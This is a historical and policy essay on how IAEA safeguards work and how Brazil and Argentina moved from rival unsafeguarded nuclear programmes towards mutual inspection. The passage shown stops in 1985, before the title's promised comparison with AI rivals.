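# Mutual Nuclear Inspection Between Brazil and Argentina, and Whether AI Rivals Could Copy It

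## What is nuclear latency, and how are nuclear programmes inspected?

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC, from its initials in Spanish and Portuguese) is a joint agency that sends Argentine specialists to inspect Brazilian nuclear sites and Brazilian specialists to inspect Argentine ones, 77 sites in all. The two governments created it in the Bilateral Agreement, a treaty they signed at Guadalajara in July 1991, in which they also promised to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes. Dunlap (2022), in *ABACC to the future*, describes it as the only two-country agency of its kind in the world.

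Neither Brazil nor Argentina had a nuclear weapon when ABACC, their joint inspection agency, began work, and neither has built one since. But both had plants and trained people that could have brought them closer to a weapon, and each knew this about the other. Specialists call this in-between condition nuclear latency. ABACC's history depends on it and on how far outsiders can check what a state in that condition is doing.

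### Why the material is the hard part

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms can sustain the very fast chain reaction that makes an explosion. In practice this means highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. In *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle and Horizontal Proliferation in the Asia-Pacific Region* (2021), Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office from 1989 to 2010, writes that the difficulty of acquiring the plants that produce these materials is a major obstacle to the spread of nuclear weapons.

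Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the lighter form that a bomb requires. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, today mostly with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, and weapon-grade uranium about 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear programmes worldwide, classifies uranium below 20% uranium-235 as "low enriched" and uranium at 20% or above as "high enriched". Low-enriched uranium needs further processing before it could serve in a weapon.

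Most of the work of enriching uranium to the 90% used in weapons is done by the time it reaches the 5% used in power stations. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 5% enrichment there are 19, and at 90% there is only one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. Most of the uranium-238 has therefore been removed by the 5% stage, and Carlson estimates that reaching it takes almost nine-tenths of the total effort. He adds that nothing inherent in any established enrichment technology stops an operator from continuing to weapon grade, and that reconfiguring a centrifuge plant to do so might take weeks or even days.

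Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors make it as a by-product when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons, and it stays in the spent fuel with highly radioactive waste until it is separated chemically, which is called reprocessing. Some countries reprocess spent fuel so they can use the plutonium as reactor fuel. Carlson considers reprocessing more troublesome than enrichment because its ordinary product is already usable in a weapon, without any reconfiguration of the plant. A stock of one tonne, which he calls modest by industry standards, would be enough for well over a hundred weapons.

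An enrichment or reprocessing plant is not in itself evidence of a weapons programme, and a government can have legitimate reasons for wanting one. One recent reason is to guard against a shortage of enriched uranium. According to a commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, Russia holds more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, the United States has passed a law banning imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028, and other countries are considering building their own plants.

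### Latency, breakout time and detection time

A state has nuclear latency when it has the technology and materials to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) used a dataset covering 1939 to 2012 and found that latency was far more common than acquiring weapons. They counted 31 countries that were latent at some time. *Atomic Ambiguity*, a study of latency and international cooperation, compares this with the 13 states that have ever had nuclear weapons, so at least 18 of the 31 never had them.

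These counts apply a narrow test, the ability to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. The test is sensible because outsiders can hope to identify the plants involved, but a state that passes it may still lack a weapon design, the non-nuclear components and any means of delivery. Public debate often ignores this difference. Sagan (2010) cites a 2005 Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons within several months, which he considers plainly misleading. The worry behind such statements is still legitimate. In 2006 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, spoke of "virtual nuclear weapons States" that could build weapons very quickly.

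Latency also leaves a state's intentions unclear. Building an enrichment plant in secret signals that a state wants weapons, but a state that builds one openly may want only fuel, or fuel now and the option of weapons later. A later government may also decide to use the plant differently. In Carlson's words, "what is unthinkable today might be considered a necessity tomorrow". A neighbour therefore gains little from reassurance about present intentions alone. It needs to know how long the state would take to build a weapon after changing its mind, and how soon the neighbour itself would find out.

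Breakout time is how long a state would need to reach the forbidden capability after deciding to break the rules. Detection time runs from the start of the violation to its discovery by the other side or by inspectors. Suppose a state could turn its stock of reactor fuel into material for one weapon in eight months. Inspectors visit every three months and need another month to analyse their samples. If the state starts cheating the day after a visit, the inspectors know by the end of the fourth month, and its neighbours have four months to protest, impose sanctions or prepare. If the state installs more machines and cuts its breakout time to three months, the same inspections would detect the cheating a month after the state had enough material for a weapon.

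Inspection of this kind therefore buys warning, and the amount of warning depends on the size of the plants and stocks as well as on the diligence of the inspectors. (Usage varies a little. In the 2001 edition of its safeguards glossary the IAEA defined detection time as the longest time that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. In the 2022 edition the IAEA means by it the time available for discovery, which is closer to breakout time. The older sense is the one meant here.)

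### What inspectors do

Safeguards are the record-keeping, measurement and inspection meant to reveal in time whether a state has diverted nuclear material to weapons. They begin with a declaration, in which the government sends the IAEA design information for every plant: its layout, the form and quantity of the nuclear material, the route the material takes through the building and how the operator measures it. The operator must also count the material. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes the resulting inventory as an itemised list of the type, quantity, location and physical form of all the material on the site, with any changes since the last report.

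Inspectors then test the declaration. They compare the operator's records with the government's reports, count fuel assemblies, weigh containers, take radiation readings that leave the material intact, and send small samples to a laboratory. The IAEA regards this accountancy, which ends in a calculation called the material balance, as the fundamental measure. Seals and cameras support it. An inspector can measure a drum in March, close it with a seal that would reveal tampering, and leave a camera running in the storeroom. In June, the inspector can check the seal and the recording instead of measuring the drum again.

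Inspectors cannot rely on counting alone because an operator could cheat in several ways. The IAEA's list includes replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, overstating what has been shipped or thrown away, and making access difficult. Seals and cameras make substitution and borrowing much harder. Under the 2001 glossary, a broken seal or a refusal of access is a possible anomaly, which inspectors must resolve before they can conclude that nothing is missing.

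Inspectors do not measure everything, so their findings rest partly on sampling. According to its 2001 glossary, the IAEA then planned its samples to give a 90% chance of detection where it wanted high assurance and a 20% chance where low assurance was enough. It usually kept the chance of a false alarm at 5% or less, because someone has to investigate every alarm. Even where the chance of detection is only 20%, a government considering cheating would have to accept that risk at each inspection, and the IAEA relies on the fear of early discovery to deter it. The IAEA concedes that the strength of this deterrent is "essentially non-quantifiable".

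Site visits are only one source of evidence. Krawec groups it into what the state reports, what the IAEA collects in the field, and everything else, including trade data, scientific papers and news reports. Analysts compare the three and reach a conclusion on each state about once a year.

### How much, and how soon

To plan inspections, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity" as its measure of how much missing material would matter. This is the approximate amount with which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive. It allows for losses in processing and is not the same as the critical mass, the least amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

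It also needs a deadline. For each class of material, the IAEA estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal components of a weapon. The timeliness goal is the target time for noticing that a significant quantity is missing. The table's quantities and conversion times come from the 2022 glossary, and its timeliness goals come from the 2001 edition.

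| Class of material | Significant quantity | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium, or high enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal; 1–3 weeks as oxide or other compounds | One month |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
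| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months | One year |

In the two lower rows, the inspection goal is about as long as the longest estimated conversion time. In the top row, it is longer. A state with stored plutonium metal might have its weapon components in ten days, so inspectors who met their one-month goal could still arrive too late. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the state has already built and tested everything else, including the non-nuclear parts, without anyone noticing, and it leaves out the time for transport and assembly. Still, Carlson concludes that a well-prepared state with separated plutonium could finish weapons well before the outside world could effectively intervene. More frequent visits offer only limited protection against this, and whether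 the state holds such material at all matters more.

The goals in the table apply where the IAEA has not been able to conclude that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. Where it has reached that conclusion, longer intervals may be enough. The IAEA has since moved towards drawing up a plan for each state, and it relies mainly on the older uniform criteria where no such plan exists.

### One plant or the whole country

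How much a neighbour can learn from inspections depends on what the inspectors may look at. Under early safeguards, a supplier that sold a reactor abroad typically insisted that the IAEA watch that reactor and its fuel, and the agreement covered only the listed items. The IAEA calls these item-specific agreements, but they are also known as partial safeguards. Even when they work perfectly, they don't cover a plant that the country's own engineers have built without foreign parts or material.

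Full safeguards, which the IAEA applies under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on a state's territory or under its control anywhere. The IAEA's governing board approved the standard text of these agreements in 1971. Moving from partial to full safeguards is a large change for a latent state, because its home-built enrichment and reprocessing plants come under inspection along with its imported reactors. Partial safeguards are now rare. Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, only India, Israel and Pakistan had partial, or item-specific, agreements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

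Even a comprehensive agreement leaves gaps. A state may withdraw material from safeguards for a military use that the agreement does not forbid, such as fuel for a submarine's reactor, if it makes an arrangement with the IAEA and promises not to make explosives from the material. The right to inspect everything also does not help inspectors find what a state has not declared. Iraq had a comprehensive agreement but ran a secret programme alongside its declared one for years before the IAEA found it in violation in 1991. That failure led to a further agreement, the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access. By Carlson's count, all six states that the IAEA has found in breach of comprehensive agreements had pursued enrichment or reprocessing in secret.

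### Two treaties, and an objection to one of them

Two treaties of the late 1960s set the terms on which Latin American states were expected to accept full safeguards. The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which opened for signature in February 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. Its members may not test, use, make, acquire, store or host them. Article 13 also requires each member to make an agreement with the IAEA for safeguards on its nuclear activities. The IAEA's *Background document prepared by the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) treats comprehensive safeguards agreements as the legal basis of this treaty and of the four later regional bans. In a separate protocol, the nuclear-weapon states promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members.

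The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. There are five: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons or any other nuclear explosive, and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

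Brazil and Argentina called this arrangement discriminatory and stayed outside the NPT until the 1990s. The treaty's text gives the charge considerable support. The cutoff date in its definition permanently closed the privileged group to new members. The five must pursue disarmament negotiations, with no deadline for results, while the others must accept full inspection from the start. The five admitted inspectors under voluntary agreements that let them choose which civil plants to offer, partly to answer the complaint that inspection put other countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. Carlson recounts that the drafters also expected the few countries with enrichment and reprocessing plants to sell these services to the rest. For a government that wanted an independent industry, this would mean permanent dependence on those suppliers.

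Defenders of the NPT could answer that the spread of nuclear weapons could not have been stopped without this inequality. In the mid-1960s people feared that 25 to 30 states would have nuclear weapons by 1990, and no treaty that required the existing five to disarm first had any prospect of acceptance. That is an argument for tolerating the inequality, but the treaty still treats states unequally. Tlatelolco was easier to defend on this point because every state in the region took on the same duties, though its safeguards clause still required them to accept IAEA inspections.

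## How close to a weapon were Brazil and Argentina, and were they racing?

In the 1970s and 1980s Brazil and Argentina each ran two nuclear programmes, one with foreign-supplied plants under partial safeguards and one with home-built plants that international inspectors had no right to enter. Generals governed Brazil from 1964 to 1985 and Argentina from 1976 to 1983.

Both governments also claimed a right to "peaceful nuclear explosions", which enthusiasts in the 1950s and 1960s hoped to use for large engineering works. The claim made foreign governments suspicious, because a device for that purpose is physically a bomb and India had described its own 1974 test as peaceful. Carasales, a former Argentine ambassador who had led his country's delegation at the Geneva disarmament conference, writes in *The So-Called Proliferator That Wasn't* (1999) that Argentina had no such project, nor even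 a serious idea for one. He finds the insistence on this right hard to explain.

### Argentina: a fuel cycle of its own

Argentina kept its nuclear work in a single body, the National Atomic Energy Commission (CNEA), founded in 1950. It reported directly to the president, and naval officers headed it for most of the years until 1983, which many outsiders took as a sign of military purpose. Carasales replies that its directors were civilian scientists and that Argentina's armed forces, unlike Brazil's, never had their own nuclear programmes.

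The CNEA's first power reactor, Atucha I, began operating in 1974. It was built with German technology and a large share of Argentine work. Embalse followed in the early 1980s, with Canadian technology and about twice the capacity. Atucha II was still unfinished in 1999. A plan for 1975 to 1985 included three more stations of 600 megawatts each during the 1980s, but the economy deteriorated and the government spent its money on other projects, such as hydroelectric dams.

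These reactors can run on natural uranium only because heavy water surrounds the fuel. Heavy water contains a heavier form of hydrogen and absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water. With these reactors, Argentina did not have to buy enriched fuel for its power stations, but it did need heavy water. Heavy-water reactors also make more plutonium per unit of electricity than the ordinary-water reactors Brazil chose.

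Argentina accepted IAEA safeguards on every plant it planned or built with foreign help, and refused them on the rest. According to Carasales, when a supplier's government held up an export licence, Argentine officials told it that the IAEA could inspect the result if it approved the sale, but that if it refused, Argentina would develop the technology itself without inspectors. He says this often worked.

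Argentina began building a reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, in 1978 and planned to start operating it in the early 1980s. The project ran into technical and financial trouble and has been suspended since 1990, according to a 2012 article in Nuclear Engineering International by Carlos Feu Alvim, ABACC's first Brazilian secretary, and Leonam dos Santos Guimarães. No safeguards agreement covered the work, but the plant's obvious source of spent fuel was Argentina's power reactors, where safeguards normally covered both the reactor and its fuel. To supply Ezeiza secretly, Argentina would have had to deceive the inspectors at Atucha or Embalse, or build another reactor that they did not inspect.

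The enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, near Bariloche in the south, was the larger surprise. The government announced in November 1983, a month before it handed power to civilians, that Argentina could enrich uranium. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which pumps repeatedly push uranium gas through porous barriers and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster.

Argentina had a civilian reason to want enrichment. The United States had refused to sell it low-enriched uranium, even under safeguards, for a research reactor that Argentina was exporting to Peru. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) connects the enrichment work in both countries to the US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which barred nuclear exports to countries without full safeguards. Both countries responded by speeding up their own enrichment programmes and keeping parts of them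 secret. In 1983 Argentina had a working enrichment method but was still far from having a stock of enriched uranium. Carasales writes that the country had now mastered the complete fuel cycle, but this overstates its progress, since the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza never opened.

He also insists that Argentina never had a nuclear weapons programme. That claim is harder to maintain after *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (Bandarra, 2025), a history based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany. Drawing on earlier research, it reports that a small military circle under General Leopoldo Galtieri, president in 1981 and 1982, pursued plutonium explosives in a loosely organised way between 1975 and 1983. The group had no plant that could supply the plutonium because Ezeiza was unfinished.

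### Brazil: a German contract and three secret programmes

Brazil was slower than Argentina to produce nuclear electricity. Its first power reactor, Angra I, started up in 1981 (Oliveira and Do Canto, 2014, *ABACC, un ejemplo de integración y transparencia*). The reactor needed enriched uranium, which Brazil wanted to make itself. In 1975 Brazil signed an agreement with West Germany for eight nuclear power stations over 15 years and the technology for the whole uranium fuel cycle. The German parliament would approve the deal only with strong verification, so the two countries made a safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1976. It covered every facility developed under the deal, but nothing that Brazil built separately.

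The deal disappointed Brazil. It relied on an experimental enrichment method, the jet nozzle, which shoots uranium gas along a curved wall so that the heavier molecules drift outwards. The method never became competitive. Spektor (2015) writes in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* that President Carter persuaded West Germany in 1977 to withhold enrichment and reprocessing technology. None of the eight reactors was running by 1990.

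From 1979 the armed forces therefore worked on their own, in what Brazilians came to call the "parallel programme". According to Spektor, the Army, Navy and Air Force each had their own laboratories, staff and budget because they were competing for scarce money. The programme was small, and he concludes from interviews and the surviving documents, which he warns are scarce, that its aim was low-level enrichment. Any talk of highly enriched uranium was about a distant, indefinite future.

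The Navy ran the most important part of Brazil's nuclear programme. It wanted a reactor for submarines, so it developed centrifuges at the unsafeguarded Aramar centre in Iperó, in the state of São Paulo. Brazil announced in September 1987 that it could enrich uranium. Submarine propulsion was a military purpose, but the Navy was the only service that argued actively against nuclear weapons, and Spektor finds that it won the struggle over money and control of the programme.

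The Army's project was a small reactor near Rio de Janeiro, fuelled with natural uranium and using graphite where Argentina used heavy water. Reactors of this kind are a classic source of weapons plutonium, but the planned size was only 0.5 megawatts. If that figure means heat output, the reactor would have made less than 200 grams of plutonium a year, by the common rule of thumb of about one gram per megawatt-day. At that rate the Army would have needed more than 40 years to make the 8 kilograms that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. The project was short of money and was not finished.

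The Air Force went furthest towards a bomb on paper. Its "Solimões" project included studies of nuclear explosive devices, according to a 1990 Brazilian congressional inquiry cited by Bandarra. The Air Force also had a base at Serra do Cachimbo, in the Amazon, with deep shafts suited to an underground test. Spektor dates the shafts' exposure to late 1986 and early 1987, though Mallea and colleagues put the discovery in 1985. The government kept denying their purpose until 1990. That September Fernando Collor, the first directly elected president since the dictatorship, went to Cachimbo and threw a spadeful of lime on the site to mark its closure.

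The shafts are the strongest physical evidence that somebody in Brazil wanted to be able to test a nuclear explosive, but they are weak evidence of how soon anyone could have done so. Digging a shaft is much easier than making the material for an explosive, and the Air Force had no plant producing any, since the centrifuges belonged to the Navy.

### The two programmes side by side

| | Argentina | Brazil | Who was ahead |
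|---|---|---|---|
| First power reactor | Atucha I, 1974; under safeguards | Angra I, 1981; under safeguards | Argentina, by about seven years |
| Fuel for power reactors | Natural uranium | Enriched uranium from abroad | Argentina, which depended less on foreign fuel |
| Enrichment | Pilcaniyeu, gaseous diffusion, announced in November 1983; no safeguards | Aramar, centrifuges, announced in September 1987; no safeguards | Argentina, by almost four years, though Brazil had the more efficient method |
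| Reprocessing | Ezeiza, begun in 1978, suspended in 1990 and never opened; no safeguards | No comparable plant | Argentina, but without a working plant |
| Work on explosives | A small military circle, 1975–83 | Air Force studies, and the shafts at Cachimbo | Brazil |
| Long-range rockets | Condor II ballistic missile | Sonda rockets and a satellite launcher | No clear leader |
| Weapon-grade material produced for a stockpile | None | None | Neither |

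Argentina led Brazil in almost all civil nuclear work until the mid-1980s. Its lead then shrank because its nuclear budget collapsed while Brazil, though also short of money, kept its enrichment work going.

Neither country had made a stock of weapon-grade uranium or separated plutonium, the most important requirement for a weapon. Both met the narrow test of nuclear latency by 1987. But a country with only a few working laboratory machines has a long breakout time, because it must build many more before it can produce 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Scholars who reject the idea of a race say that both countries were nowhere near producing weapon-grade uranium or separated plutonium on an industrial scale. A centrifuge plant of the size Brazil eventually hoped for would have had a much shorter breakout time.

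### The case for calling it a race

Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the IAEA, said at ABACC's thirtieth-anniversary celebration that the agency had helped end "a potential disastrous nuclear arms race". The word "potential" leaves open whether the race had started. American officials warned in a National Intelligence Estimate of 8 September 1982, quoted in Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015), that if one country built a nuclear device, this would upset security relations across the region and might push another to seek a weapon as fast as it could. Their warning is little evidence of whether either country was building one. According to Spektor, the CIA saw major incentives for weapons on both sides, but Mallea and colleagues note that it also came to report that neither country had a weapons programme.

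The way the two states treated each other is better evidence. Their security doctrines named each other as major potential threats, and both armed forces had plans for a war. They quarrelled bitterly through the 1970s over dams on the Paraná River. No Brazilian president visited Argentina for more than four decades before 1980. João Resende-Santos, one of the scholars who think the rivalry was escalating dangerously, argues that each country wanted nuclear technology as insurance against the other's ambitions, and that by 1976 strategists on both sides had concluded that both countries were capable of building weapons.

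The suspicion continued after military rule ended. In 1985 a former Brazilian military minister said publicly that Brazil would have its first bomb in 1990. Bandarra found that such statements were among the reasons Argentina's first civilian government, under Raúl Alfonsín, proposed a regional inspection body the following year.

The sharpest argument against the innocent reading of Argentina's programme is *Argentina and the Bomb* (Karp, 2000), a letter by the political scientist Aaron Karp answering Carasales. Karp agrees that there was no order to build a weapon and that prestige was the main motive, but he thinks powerful people worked to keep the option open, taking up technology as it became available. His main evidence is the Condor II, an intermediate-range missile on which Argentina spent heavily in the 1980s. The Air Force resisted when President Menem tried to close the project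 down, and Karp sees little purpose in such a missile without a nuclear warhead. He also objects to Carasales's standard of proof. Under it, he writes, nobody could have called India a determined proliferator until it decided to test in 1998, two months before the explosions.

Carasales replied that Karp would let governments punish a country on suspicion and rumour. He had already said of the missile that, in his experience of Argentine policymaking, nobody ever considered putting a nuclear weapon on it. He was a participant with a reputation to defend, but a missile is weak evidence by itself. Karp's argument is strongest on the narrower point that a state can prepare an option for years without ever deciding to use it.

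### What the historians found about intent

Jacques Hymans, an American political scientist, went to Buenos Aires expecting to find a bomb programme. *Argentina's nuclear ambition* (Hymans 2009) summarises the usual view that a country which sought complete technological independence and resisted the non-proliferation treaties must have wanted the bomb. In *Understanding the Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation*, he describes questioning Conrado Varotto, the scientist who had led the secret enrichment project. Varotto was guarded for most of two hours, then said that the bomb is either "in the human heart" or it is not. His remark proves nothing about the plant, but Hymans's wider research changed the argument. Mallea and colleagues cite it to support their finding that the people who argued for a weapon were few, isolated and without political support. They also count him among the scholars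 who think that Argentines and Brazilians never saw each other as enemies in the way that Indians and Pakistanis have.

Mallea and colleagues draw their own evidence from a three-day meeting in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012. They gave former Argentine and Brazilian officials about 200 pages of documents from the time, many newly declassified, and questioned them about what each side had believed about the other. They wanted to test for a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions frighten its neighbour into taking precautions of its own, until both are less safe than before. They concluded that the case did not fit this pattern. Some officials were suspicious, and a fringe of the Brazilian military wanted a bomb, but neither side seems to have seriously expected the other to be able to build one soon. Some Brazilian officers did say that Brazil should match Argentina, but Mallea and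 colleagues read this mostly as part of the military's struggle with President José Sarney, the civilian who took office in 1985.

Spektor, who moderated the meeting, adds that Brazilian leaders did not find Argentina's nuclear progress threatening enough to respond with measures of their own. His paper and the oral history come from the same research, so they should count as one body of evidence. The oral history's editors admit that former diplomats like to remember cooperation as smoother than it was, and that the documents often contradicted them. The secret projects also left few documents, and no Air Force officer took part in the meeting.

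The dates support the historians' view that neither country started enriching because the other had succeeded. Brazil's parallel programme began in 1979, four years before Argentina announced Pilcaniyeu, and Argentina's enrichment project was running in secret long before Brazil announced its own. Neither could have been responding to the other's success unless their intelligence services knew much more than the governments disclosed. The simpler explanation is that both had just run into the same American export ban. Argentina also had more urgent enemies than Brazil. It came close to war with Chile in 1978 and lost a war to Britain in 1982.

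Even so, "prestige and autonomy" does not explain everything. Carasales himself uses the word "race" when he writes that rivalry drove both countries into perhaps unnecessary nuclear spending, purely to keep level with each other. They were competing in technology and status, as they had in other fields for generations. He also concedes that Argentina probably refused to limit its nuclear options partly because Brazil might one day explode a device, a reason Argentine governments never gave officially. Everyone assumed that if Brazil did so, Argentina would have to follow. He suspects that Brazil and Chile refused for the same reason.

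This is hedging, which fits nearly everything on both sides of the dispute. Neither government had ordered a bomb, and neither was speeding up because it feared the other's, but each kept the means to follow if the other went first. Feu Alvim and Guimarães, writing from the Brazilian side, similarly judge that if Brazil had moved towards a weapon, rivalry would have drawn Argentina or another neighbour into an arms race. On this view the main danger was a test at Cachimbo. Argentina would have felt obliged to respond, whether the government in Brasília had planned the test as a threat or the Air Force had pushed it through for its own reasons.

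Argentina knew about the shafts, although Brazil never officially told it, and chose to do nothing about them. The Argentine officials Spektor interviewed called this "strategic patience". They knew how divided Brazil's nuclear establishment was and that the three services were fighting over budgets, and they had little fear of the result. Alfonsín, who took office a month after the Pilcaniyeu announcement, had another reason for restraint. According to Americas Quarterly, he saw that an arms race with Brazil was possible and that paying for one could wreck Argentina's return to democracy.

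## How did the two countries get from secrecy to mutual inspection?

Argentina could be patient about the Cachimbo shafts partly because its officials had discussed nuclear matters with Brazil's, on and off, for more than twenty years, though most of the talks produced no results. In 1962 the two governments agreed to take turns in a Latin American seat on the IAEA's board, and their diplomats later worked closely together on the Treaty of Tlatelolco. Carasales sees almost unbroken cooperation from then until ABACC. Dunlap (2017), in *Parallel Power Play*, a history of the two programmes, disagrees, arguing that a quarrel over a dam wiped out the early progress. The number of failed drafts from those years supports Dunlap's view.

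### The dam dispute, 1967–1979

Brazil and Paraguay planned a huge hydroelectric dam at Itaipu on the Paraná River, a few kilometres upstream of the Argentine border. Argentina and Paraguay planned another, Corpus Christi, downstream, and the Argentines feared that Itaipu would leave it short of water. The dispute lasted from 1967 to 1979 and reached the United Nations. Mallea and colleagues count four failed attempts in the same years to draft a nuclear cooperation agreement. Brazil began three, in 1967, 1972 and 1979, and Argentina's nuclear commission, the CNEA, began one in 1974.

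The 1974 attempt came just after India's nuclear test, when foreign governments were watching both countries closely. Jorge Cosentino, the director of Argentina's Atucha reactor, went to Brazil in June to propose an exchange of information, and in July he showed a group from Brazil's war college around his plant. According to Dunlap, he was remarkably open. He told them how much heavy water the reactor had needed, that its plutonium was under IAEA safeguards, and that Argentina had no plans to separate it for fuel. A Brazilian diplomat with a long list of technical questions asked how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, which affects how suitable the plutonium is for weapons. Cosentino replied, "You don't need to worry, we're not building the bomb!"

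Cosentino may well have been telling the truth, but within five years Argentina had begun building the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, and the visitors could not have foreseen this from what they had learned at Atucha.

Brazil's foreign ministry liked the idea of an agreement because it would help to answer foreign talk of a race for the bomb. President Ernesto Geisel wrote on the ministry's memorandum that cooperation would have to wait until the two countries had settled their pending issues, including the Itaipu dam. In August 1979 Brazil suggested adding nuclear cooperation to the agenda, and this time Argentina answered that the dam issue had to be settled first.

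Meanwhile outsiders were proposing inspection schemes. In an archival study of the proposals made between 1967 and 1992, Bandarra found one from 1974 by West German negotiators under Ambassador Werner Ungerer. They suggested a regional body called SUDATOM, modelled on Euratom, the European agency that carries out its own nuclear inspections. Brazil and Argentina would be the first members, and other South American states could follow. The Germans had commercial motives, since they wanted to sell eight reactors to Brazil, which refused to sign the NPT. Ungerer also hoped to repeat the model in other regions. The Brazilians were not convinced and settled for the 1976 agreement with the IAEA, which covered only what they built with German help.

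Paul Findley, a Republican congressman from Illinois, made the second proposal in 1977. He wanted Brazil and Argentina to renounce nuclear explosives and let each other's inspectors into their nuclear plants, without having to join either treaty. He presented the plan in both capitals, published it in the Washington Post, and then put it to Argentina's president and Brazil's vice-president in person. Brazilian officials dismissed it as a private initiative, and the Carter administration was sceptical too. Argentina's foreign ministry thought the plan might reduce foreign pressure on the country's home-built programme and ease relations with Canada, its reactor supplier, which had tightened its terms after the Indian test.

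Findley's plan resembles what Argentina offered Brazil eight years later. Mallea and colleagues emphasize this resemblance and report that the Argentines tried repeatedly in the following years to interest Brazil in a similar scheme. Bandarra is more cautious and says the extent of Findley's influence is still unclear. Argentina certainly had its own reasons to want such an arrangement. In November 1977 it told the US secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, that it would in principle ratify Tlatelolco and postpone its reprocessing plant if Brazil did the same. Vance then went to Brazil but failed to get a matching promise.

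The dam dispute ended on 19 October 1979, when Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay signed an agreement that fixed water levels and limits so that both projects could go ahead. Argentina accepted Brazil's plans for Itaipu, and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the agreement on the river. The settlement removed the condition each government had used to put off nuclear talks, though nobody disclosed anything about nuclear plants.

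### Two military governments sign an agreement

Seven months later General João Figueiredo, Brazil's president, travelled to Argentina and signed the two countries' first nuclear cooperation agreement with General Jorge Videla. In January the CNEA's head, Carlos Castro Madero, had sent the Brazilians a proposal covering scientific exchange and technical consultation. The agreement provided for no inspections, and each government kept quiet about its own enrichment project.

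Mallea and colleagues stress that two dictatorships made this agreement, disagreeing with scholars who date serious nuclear cooperation from the return of civilian rule. They are right that cooperation began under military rule, though the two generals agreed to cooperate only on what they were willing to show. Still, the agreement gave the nuclear commissions a legal basis for regular contact, and diplomats on both sides framed their 1985 proposals as additions to it.

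In November 1983, a few weeks before the Argentine military left office, President Reynaldo Bignone wrote to Figueiredo that Argentina had learned to enrich uranium at Pilcaniyeu, and that the purpose was peaceful. He sent the letter before the public announcement. Figueiredo replied with congratulations, though a Brazilian diplomat then on the National Security Council staff later recalled that the news had come as a surprise. Argentina also gave advance notice to the IAEA and to every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Britain, with which it had been at war the year before. Even so, according to Mallea and colleagues, the Brazilians took the president's personal letter as a sign that Argentina was taking special care of the relationship.

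Brazil also looked for evidence beyond the letter. A diplomat at its embassy in Buenos Aires studied the electricity supply at Pilcaniyeu. Gaseous diffusion needs a great deal of power to drive its compressors, and he concluded that the site did not have enough to enrich uranium on a significant scale. This simple form of verification did not require Argentina's agreement. It also addressed the plant's size, which mattered more for Brazil's security than its existence.

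On 3 December 1983 Brazil made an offer of its own. According to the Wilson Center dossier *The Brazilian Proposal to Renounce Peaceful Nuclear Explosions and the Argentine Response*, Figueiredo's foreign minister suggested a joint declaration that neither country intended to make nuclear explosives. He proposed it to Dante Caputo, who was about to become foreign minister in Raúl Alfonsín's civilian government. Alfonsín accepted. Figueiredo liked the idea too but passed it to the agencies that ran Brazil's nuclear programme, which had doubts about the timing and about how others might later interpret the promise. The two presidents were supposed to announce the declaration at a meeting that never took place. The offer would have required Brazil to disclose little, since it included no means of checking.

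### What Argentina offered in 1985, and what Brazil declined

In February 1985 Alfonsín told Brazil's president-elect, Tancredo Neves, that Argentine technicians were studying a safeguards system for Latin America, and in March he said so publicly. Neves died before taking office, and his vice-president, José Sarney, became president. Diplomats from eight countries, including Pakistan and the United States, asked Brazil's foreign ministry whether the two neighbours were about to inspect each other.

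The ministry's officials were wary. In a classified note of 30 April, *Information to the Chief of DEC, 'Nuclear Energy. Brazil-Argentina Relations.'* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1985), they reasoned that Alfonsín wanted to protect his programme from suspicion and make it easier to finance while Argentina renegotiated its foreign debt. They feared that a regional system would involve "reciprocal concessions that Brazil may not be ready to offer", and they wanted to learn the details early so that Brazil would not have to refuse in public.

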